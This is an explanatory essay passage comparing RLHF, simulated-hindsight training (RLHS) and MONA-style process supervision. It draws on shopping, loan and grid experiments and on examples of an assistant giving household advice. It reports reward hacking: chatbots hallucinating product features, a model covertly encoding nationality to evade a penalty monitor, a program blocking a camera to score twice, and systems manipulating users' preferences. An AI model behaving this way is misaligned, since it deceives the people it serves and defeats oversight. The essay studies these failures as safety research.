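A simulation has to stop somewhere, and harm may come later. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rater can miss. If the simulation covers $N$ steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants can be wrong by at most

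$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits at any one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first missing step after $N$ can change the difference by at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$, and the limit for each later step is $\gamma$ times the one before. Adding the limits for all the missing steps gives the expression above.

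The table shows this limit when the benefit at each step can vary by 1.

| Steps simulated, N | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 81 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 60 |
| Largest possible difference | 10 | 100 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, looking only fifty steps ahead introduces almost no error, partly because the formula gives late events so little weight. A loss at step 51 counts for less than half a percent of the same loss today. For someone who cares more about the distant future and sets $\gamma$ at 0.99, looking only fifty steps ahead could miss more than half of what matters.

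The limit also applies to raters' choices. Suppose one response is better by half a point, so that a rater who saw everything would choose it 62% of the time. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a rater who saw 20 steps might choose it anywhere from 36% to 83% of the time, so most raters could prefer the worse response. For a rater who saw 50 steps, the range is 61% to 63%.

The formula covers only what happens after the simulation stops. It assumes the simulated steps are right, so simulating further helps only if the simulator can predict that far. The shop doesn't test this, because the outcome is settled as soon as the product arrives. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

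### Results in the simulated shop

In January 2025, Liang and colleagues reported these results for Llama 2 7B on the shopping task. They converted the satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, on which 0.97 corresponds to 4.94 out of 5.

| Feedback used in training | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
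| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | +0.24 | 0.33 | +0.23 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers rated almost perfectly but that left them much worse off than if they had bought nothing. The harm was greater with PPO than with DPO. Training on hindsight feedback, which raters gave after seeing a simulated outcome, led to far lower ratings but positive utility. Telling customers about every product raised utility a little further.

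A utility of 0.18 is still low. If each product were equally likely to have a feature, lack it or not list it, at least one of three products would have it about 70% of the time, so a perfect assistant would average about 0.7.

The researchers also replaced the large world model with Llama 2 7B, the model they were training. Its predictions were less accurate, yet the chatbot trained on them with PPO had a rating of 0.49 and a utility of +0.12. The drop in utility from +0.18 is not much larger than the reported uncertainty, so in this task the simulator didn't have to be more capable than the assistant.

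Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern. Liang and colleagues also report better results than with immediate feedback when they applied the method to restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

### What real customers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy.

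Raters rated the chatbot immediately. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on that choice.

| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
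| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight chatbot, but not detectably among those who used the other one. Immediate ratings are more informative when the assistant isn't misleading the rater.

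The averages and their spread also suggest that much of the gain came from customers avoiding unsuitable purchases. If every utility were exactly 1, 0 or −1, about 47% of people using the first chatbot would have bought something unsuitable, compared with about 6% of those using the second. The share making a suitable purchase would have risen from 31% to 49%, and the share buying nothing from 22% to 46%. These figures are rough because the rule also allows values between 0 and 1.

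#### How strong this evidence is

The difference in second ratings has a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸, the value you get if you treat the 200 participants as independent. But the researchers wrote the chatbots' replies in advance, so participants who asked the same question in the same scenario got the same answer. The study compares the chatbots on only ten shopping problems, so the p-value is weaker evidence that the result would hold for other problems than it appears.

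The same caution applies to false claims. Across the ten scenarios, Liang and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 80% for the first chatbot and 0% for the second. If 0% means no false answers in ten, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

Participants didn't spend their own money or take a television home, and the task took about five minutes. The outcome they saw was a fact about the product, not a model's prediction. The study is good evidence that the second chatbot served its customers better, but it doesn't test whether people can judge advice well after reading a simulated outcome.

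### Performance on other tasks

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Liang and colleagues gave standard tests to Llama 3 8B before training and to the two versions trained in the shop. Higher scores are better, except on the two measures marked "lower is better".

| Test | Before | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
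| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, hallucination (average of four) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM, revealing them (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The version trained with hindsight did best in every row. It even beat the original model, which is surprising because the training covered only shopping. But many of the gains are small, and the published scores have no margins of error.

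HaluEval measures how well a model detects hallucinations, which is different from honesty. The model reads a response and answers yes or no to whether it contains a hallucination. Guessing would score about 0.50 on a balanced test, so none of the three versions was good at the task. A model could get better at spotting false statements in the responses it reads without making fewer of its own.

### Why the simulator must not read the assistant's claims

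If the world model predicts the outcome from the whole conversation, it may predict a sharp 8K picture because the chatbot said that television B has 8K. The rater would then see the chatbot's claim confirmed in the simulation and reward it.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Only the simulated customer reads it.

Even a small leak can reverse a label. In the earlier example with an unlisted resolution, 40% of similar televisions had 8K, and buying one was worth +1 if the claim was true and −1 if it was false. Suppose the simulator puts weight $c$ on the chatbot's claim and the rest on the true frequency. Its probability that the set has 8K is then

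$$q = 0.4(1-c) + c = 0.4 + 0.6c$$

On average, the purchase appears worthwhile once $q$ passes 0.5, which happens when $c$ is just over one sixth. Even a simulator that mostly ignores the chatbot can therefore reward it for a false promise.

Excluding the conversation is easy in a shop, where a separate table lists the facts. With the washing machine, the facts are in the conversation. The simulator's input must include that the woman fitted a new door seal last month, which only she can report, and that she mixed bleach with vinegar. The simulator must not rely on the assistant's claim that this mixture would stop the leak.

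A developer could have another model extract the user's facts and the recommended action, and pass on only those. But users repeat what assistants tell them. If the woman writes "since the seal is dirty, how long should I scrub it?", her message now includes the assistant's diagnosis as a fact.

### Advice that the simulator overrates

Hiding the conversation from the world model removes the reward for false promises about a given choice. But the assistant's advice also affects which choice the user makes, and the world model can be less accurate about some choices than others.

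The score from a simulation can be written as

$$\text{score}(a) = U(a) + e(a)$$

where $a$ is the user's action, $U(a)$ is its true utility, and $e(a)$ is the simulator's error for that action. An error that is the same for every action does no harm. But suppose calling a technician is worth 0.5 and the simulator predicts exactly that, while waiting until November is worth −0.2 and the simulator predicts 0.6, because it underestimates how quickly water ruins a floor. Raters who see these outcomes will mostly prefer the advice to wait. The assistant will learn to recommend waiting even if it never makes a false promise.

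Using the assistant's own model as the simulator adds to this risk, because simulated hindsight can't correct a mistake that the assistant and the simulator share. If the model has wrongly learned that vinegar makes bleach safer, it will recommend the mixture and then predict a clean seal and no fumes.

The result for Llama 2 7B doesn't settle how much a simulator's errors matter. Its errors were presumably about whether particular products had particular features. If these errors differ from product to product, a chatbot can't raise its score much by steering customers towards them. A simulator that always underestimates water damage makes the same mistake for thousands of users, so a chatbot can raise its score much more by exploiting it.

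*Look Back* (2026) describes a related method that also depends on accurate predictions. It starts from something that happened and uses a world model to simulate what other actions would have led to. This helps separate the effect of an action from luck, but the training signal is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the world model is exact.

### Whether the gain came from simulation

Llama 3.1 70B produced the labels in these experiments. Liang and colleagues compared it with human participants in ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 people judging each one. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 70%. The majority choice also doesn't show how many people disagreed.

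The shop is an easy setting for hindsight, because each requirement is a single feature that a product either has or lacks. In January 2025, Liang and colleagues wrote that the system gives the evaluator "ground truth information about the outcome". In the later version, they describe a world model that simulates the outcome, but the figures for partial hindsight are the same, so they may show what happens when raters learn the actual outcome. The test with the weaker world model is better evidence about imperfect simulation.

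A developer may not need a simulation if the truth is available during training. A judge who could read the product table would see that it lists no resolution for television B, and could mark the chatbot down for inventing one. The comparison with immediate feedback doesn't show whether the benefit comes from seeing consequences or from checking a fact. Researchers could test this by training a third chatbot on immediate ratings from judges who had the product table. If it did as well as the one trained with hindsight, the simulated purchase would have added nothing.

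Simulation could add more where no table has the answer, as with the plan to keep the washing machine until November. But the simulator then has to estimate the odds of a breakdown and the damage from the leak, and the shop experiments don't show how accurate those estimates would be.

The chatbots were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and are now old, since Liang and colleagues presented the first version of their work in 2024. Current assistants may invent fewer product features, which would leave less for the method to fix. Current models may also simulate outcomes better, and Liang and colleagues expect the method to benefit as predictions improve.

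### Simulators that get the odds wrong

A simulator can run the same decision many times, while one real follow-up shows only a single outcome. This matters when bad outcomes are rare. In the earlier example, an answer gains one point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points the tenth time. Raters who each saw a single outcome preferred this answer to a harmless one about 66% of the time. If they saw a summary of 100 simulated outcomes, with an average of −1.1 points, they would prefer it only about 25% of the time.

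This works only if the disaster appears in about ten of the 100 simulations, so the simulator has to get the frequencies right, not just produce plausible outcomes.

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found with a simulated robot that preference training can damage a model's ability to predict how likely each outcome is. The robot's arm pushes a small cube towards a goal, past an object it should not touch. Each push can end in one of 12 ways, depending on where the cube stops, whether it hits the object and whether it falls. The researchers ran every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew how often each result occurred.

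They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict these frequencies from a written description. On layouts it hadn't seen, its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge saw two possible results and chose the one closer to what had happened. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these choices into training signals.

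Although the judge was always truthful, the training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto results that did not occur in any of the 80 runs. In one case, the predicted chance of a hazard rose to 36.7%, when the true chance was 20%.

#### Why truthful comparisons misled the model

Suppose a repair leaves the floor dry 60% of the time, floods it 40% of the time, and never leaves a small puddle. A judge compares two of these three results and chooses the one closer to what happened.

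Dry beats puddle 60% of the time, and dry beats flood 60% of the time. Puddle also beats flood 60% of the time, because a small puddle is closer to a dry floor than a flood is. The puddle wins half of its comparisons overall without ever having occurred. If the judge sees all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry probabilities are these:

| Result | True probability | After Bradley–Terry training |
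|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 60% | 43% |
| Small puddle | 0% | 33% |
| Flood | 40% | 25% |

More comparisons won't help, because these are the probabilities that fit the comparisons best. Shi and colleagues calculated the equivalent values for the robot before training, and the model ended up close to them.

Someone who knows how the judge decides can work out the right probabilities from the comparisons. Dry beats puddle only when the floor was dry, and flood beats puddle only when there was a flood, so their win rates against puddle give the chances of a dry floor (60%) and a flood (40%). These add up to 100%, so the chance of a puddle is zero. When Shi and colleagues included the judge's rule in the training formula, the model assigned no more than about one percentage point of probability to results that never occurred.

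#### What the distortion cost

The wrong probabilities led to worse decisions in some cases. The researchers allowed a push only if the predicted chance of a hazard was 23% or less, a limit they had chosen for the original model. After Bradley–Terry training, the model wrongly blocked about 13% of all pushes, compared with 1.7% before. Choosing a new limit removed the loss in decision quality, but required the true frequencies that the comparisons were meant to replace. When the researchers excluded physically impossible results, about 29 percentage points of probability were still assigned to the wrong results, but decisions were only slightly worse on average.

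This result comes from one small model on one task, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens to a simulator of washing machines or family quarrels. Ordinary preference training is also different because it uses people's judgments of which response they like better. Still, an assistant trained this way is a convenient simulator, and a developer shouldn't assume that its probabilities are accurate because its predictions sound sensible. Shi and colleagues had good results when they trained the model on what happened instead of on comparisons. A simulator of the effects of advice could similarly be trained on the reports that users send back after acting on it.

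### Simulated users who differ from real ones

RLHS also has to predict what the user would do and how she would feel about the result. In a shop she chooses among four options, but someone with a leaking machine might clean the seal, call her brother, ignore the advice, or follow only part of it.

*TellOnce* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones in programming. It uses records of five AI researchers working with coding agents, which include 357 corrections of the agent. The simulated users' corrections recovered the preference behind the real correction in about 67% of these cases. They missed it in the rest, even though each researcher's preferences were visible in their own corrections. Preferences about a quarrel or a career may be harder to recover.

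*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) presents a way to improve a simulated user by comparing it with the real one. The method starts with a written description of the user, taken from a conversation. Several models use the description to play the user in new conversations. A judging model then lists how their behaviour differs from the real user's, and another model uses those comments to revise the description. Using several models makes it less likely that the revision only fits how one of them behaves. The comparison is limited to what people say in a conversation and doesn't cover what they do afterwards.

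### Comparing simulations with what happened

A developer can check a simulator with fewer real outcomes than she would need to train an assistant. She could record the simulator's predictions for a random sample of users, wait, and ask those users what happened. Suppose the simulator predicts that 80% of people who keep a leaking washing machine until November will have an undamaged floor, but only 60 of 100 do. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

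She would have to make this comparison separately for each kind of advice. A simulator that overrates the results of waiting and underrates the results of calling a technician could be right on average and still teach the assistant to recommend waiting. She would also have to repeat the comparison after each round of training, because the new assistant will give more of whatever advice the simulator overrates.

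## The objection to rewarding outcomes at all

Delayed ratings and simulated outcomes are both ways to give a response more reward if things turn out better after someone acts on it. Some AI safety researchers think outcomes are the wrong thing to reward, at least in very capable systems. They would have an overseer, the person or system that supplies the reward, judge whether a response is sensible given what people can understand now. In the washing machine example, the overseer would check that response B asks useful questions and explains the possible causes correctly. The reward would not depend on whether the floor later stayed dry.

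The objection is that rewarding outcomes may lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way the developer would not want, for instance by improving the measurement instead of the result.

### Approving a step before its result is known

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would consider good "upon reflection". A goal-directed agent picks whichever action best achieves its goal. If its goal is to satisfy a user who has a leak, it might persuade her to put up with a wet floor because that is easier than fixing the leak. An approval-directed agent would do this only if its operator, after thinking it over, would consider it good.

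Stuhlmüller and Byun made a broader case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay for the research organisation Ought. Its main part, *The spectrum* (2022), contrasts training a system on its final results with checking the reasoning behind each step. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. An AI business adviser could learn from the returns on past decisions, or it could imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor approved in advance.

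Ought gives two reasons for preferring the supervisor's approval. Results are expensive or impossible to collect for some tasks, such as forecasts that cover decades, and a system has no incentive to game a measure of results that isn't used to train it. Ought also concedes that developers will be tempted to use results anyway, because training a whole system on one metric can nearly always improve that metric. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

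### MONA's rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this position into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system that works in several steps learns to choose the action at step $i$ that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that step, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the sum covers all the later rewards. MONA replaces this with

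$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. An action earns credit for its future benefits only if the overseer expects them. She can ask the system to explain the action, consult forecasters or commission weeks of research, but she must not base the forecast on what happened after the action.

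Suppose an assistant tells the woman that all washing machines leak a little, and a week later asks if she is satisfied. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first message would get some of the credit for her later satisfaction, so the assistant could increase its reward by lowering her expectations. With MONA, the reward for that message would depend only on the overseer's opinion of it at the time, and the overseer might well think it false.

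#### Hidden nationality in loan decisions

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, first summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any summary that mentioned it. But Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model earned +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

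After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4 but almost never incurred a penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income.

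The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, but its summaries earned no credit for the decisions that followed. Changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions. It scored about 0.4, lower than the other model, so someone who looked only at the decision scores would have chosen the other model.

The researchers then changed how they calculated the approval. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and rewarded the summary according to the result. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the model again learned to signal nationality. This experiment is the most relevant to simulated hindsight, which also has a model act on a response and rewards the response based on what follows.

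The researchers designed the task so that cheating would be rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show how often cheating would happen in practice. Farquhar and colleagues also don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can mostly detect and correct reward hacking. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

#### When the overseer is less than perfect

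The method depends heavily on how good the forecasts are. In another of the MONA tasks, a program on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but a program that blocks the camera first can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's published data, that with ordinary training the program cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task properly 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

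Those approvals came from a perfect solution the researchers had computed in advance. Heath replaced them with forecasts from simple models trained on examples. The best version never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. More training might have improved the result. It might also have brought the cheating back, because a program that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat.

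### When the assistant changes the person who rates it

In the grid task, the program tampered with a camera. If a developer rewards an assistant for a user's later satisfaction, the user's mind does the measuring instead, and the assistant has had weeks of conversation in which to change it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system can either show conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob dislikes them and would score the first piece at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then score each further piece at +100. Three pieces would total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone earns 0, a system that maximises the sum of his scores over three or more steps will convert him, even though every score is sincere.

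With these numbers, a delayed rating could make the problem worse. Bob would immediately rate the first piece −100, which would teach the system not to show it. If the developer asked him about it a month later, he would rate it +100, and even a system that looked only one step ahead would learn to show it. Something similar may already happen in real conversations, since Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average.

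Scoring everything by Bob's original wishes would prevent his conversion. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep supplying him with them and have no reason to help him think again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

A developer also can't simply forbid influence, because people often want to be influenced, for example by a teacher. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system's best course was often to do nothing. Shortening the system's planning horizon helped only partly, because it could remove some incentives to influence people but create others.

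The danger is smaller when the outcome is a fact. Persuading the woman that damp is normal would raise the rating she gives, but the floor would still be damp. But if the developer learns about the floor only from her, the same persuasion could change what she reports.

### Replies to the objection

An overseer's forecast is a foresight value, so a response can sway it too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but note that it leaves the incentive to sway the overseer's approval. They classify sycophancy as a single-step reward hack, a kind of hack MONA can't prevent.

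This concession matters because most failures of immediate ratings happen within a single step. For example, a chatbot can falsely claim 8K resolution without any long-term plan. Ordinary RLHF already comes close to following MONA's rule, because it gives each response one rating without information about the outcome. MONA would mainly add a question about future usefulness, and people answered such questions poorly when they judged plans and research ideas that no one had tried yet.

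Farquhar and colleagues accept that Liang and colleagues' method addresses sycophancy, but they consider it riskier for future superhuman systems because feedback from outcomes can encourage strategies that unfold over many steps. They would rather tackle sycophancy with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Such methods would help if the rater could have found the flaw by checking, but they would help less with the plan to keep the washing machine until November.

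In the discussion under a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, a reader asked whether a system trained this way would learn to fool its judges. Shah thought that a fairly weak system would be inefficient but still useful. For instance, an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu page, but she could then approve going back and clicking the booking link. He would also let her see the immediate result of each click. An overseer can correct mistakes this way on a website, where they appear on the next page, but advice about a career or a marriage has no such immediate result for her to check.

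#### Insulating the outcome from the response

A simulated outcome can be protected from the chatbot's claims in a way that a rater's forecast can't. In Liang and colleagues' method, for example, the world model is never given those claims. A developer could also have someone who hasn't read the conversation judge the result. That would guard against the problem with Bob, because the conversation would not have changed the judge's beliefs.

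The loan experiment shows a problem this would not solve. The summary affected the result through the decision it led to, so hiding the summary from whoever scored the decision would not have helped. In the simulated shop, the chatbot likewise affects the result through what the customer buys. This influence does good in the shop, because the score depends on whether the product suits the customer, but it did harm in the loan task, because the score rewarded decisions that matched nationality. Farquhar and colleagues are most concerned about scores that are wrong in ways nobody has noticed, and Liang and colleagues about raters who predict badly, but a developer could have both problems.

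#### Learning from outcomes without rewarding them

A developer can also use outcomes only to compare finished versions of the assistant before a release, so that training never rewards the assistant for making a particular user happier a month later. A developer who always kept the version that users later liked best would still gradually select for influence. But choosing between a few versions a year gives a model far fewer chances to exploit the measure than training on every response does.

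Developers can also use outcomes to train overseers. If raters know how often keeping a leaking machine has ruined the floor, they can mark down advice to keep one before anyone else follows it. A model could also learn to predict these outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues point out a risk in relying on a forecaster more capable than the overseer. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signs of nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed. A forecaster trained on later satisfaction could similarly give high marks to messages like the ones that converted Bob. It would be safer to train the forecaster on facts, such as the state of the floor, and to have it give reasons the overseer can check. Ought describes a more limited use, in which a predictor of long-term results only chooses between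 actions people already consider about equally good.

### Which mistakes to accept

A system that isn't rewarded for outcomes can miss good actions, even when its overseer is careful. In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have foreseen its value. Their method can still do better than its overseer. They prove that if the approvals correctly reflect how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained system does at least as well as the expert.

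The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | Mistakes it accepts | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the overseer's forecast only | Convincing bad advice earns reward, and good advice that nobody understands does not | Harm would be severe, people can check the reasoning, and the assistant could affect later measurements |
| Reward real outcomes | The assistant may learn to influence the user or the measurement | Mistakes are cheap, and results are quick to check and hard to fake |
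| Reward simulated outcomes | The assistant may exploit the simulator's errors or steer the user's choices | Real trials would be slow or dangerous, and the developer has checked the simulator against real cases |
| Use outcomes only to evaluate models or train forecasters | The assistant improves more slowly, and the forecaster may miss new kinds of failure | Outcomes are informative, but the assistant could influence how users report them |

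One assistant may need several of these approaches. A developer could reward code for passing tests that the assistant can't see or edit, because a failed test does little harm. She should use chemistry to reject a recipe that mixes bleach and vinegar, without waiting for an outcome.

The man who quarrelled with his sister is a harder case. An overseer can check whether a reply is fair to the sister on the facts given, but not whether it will end the quarrel. The man's own rating at Christmas is suspect, because by then the assistant may have convinced him that he is better off without her. The developer could still ask him whether he and his sister are speaking. It could use his answer to compare versions of the assistant or to train forecasters, rather than to reward the reply he received.
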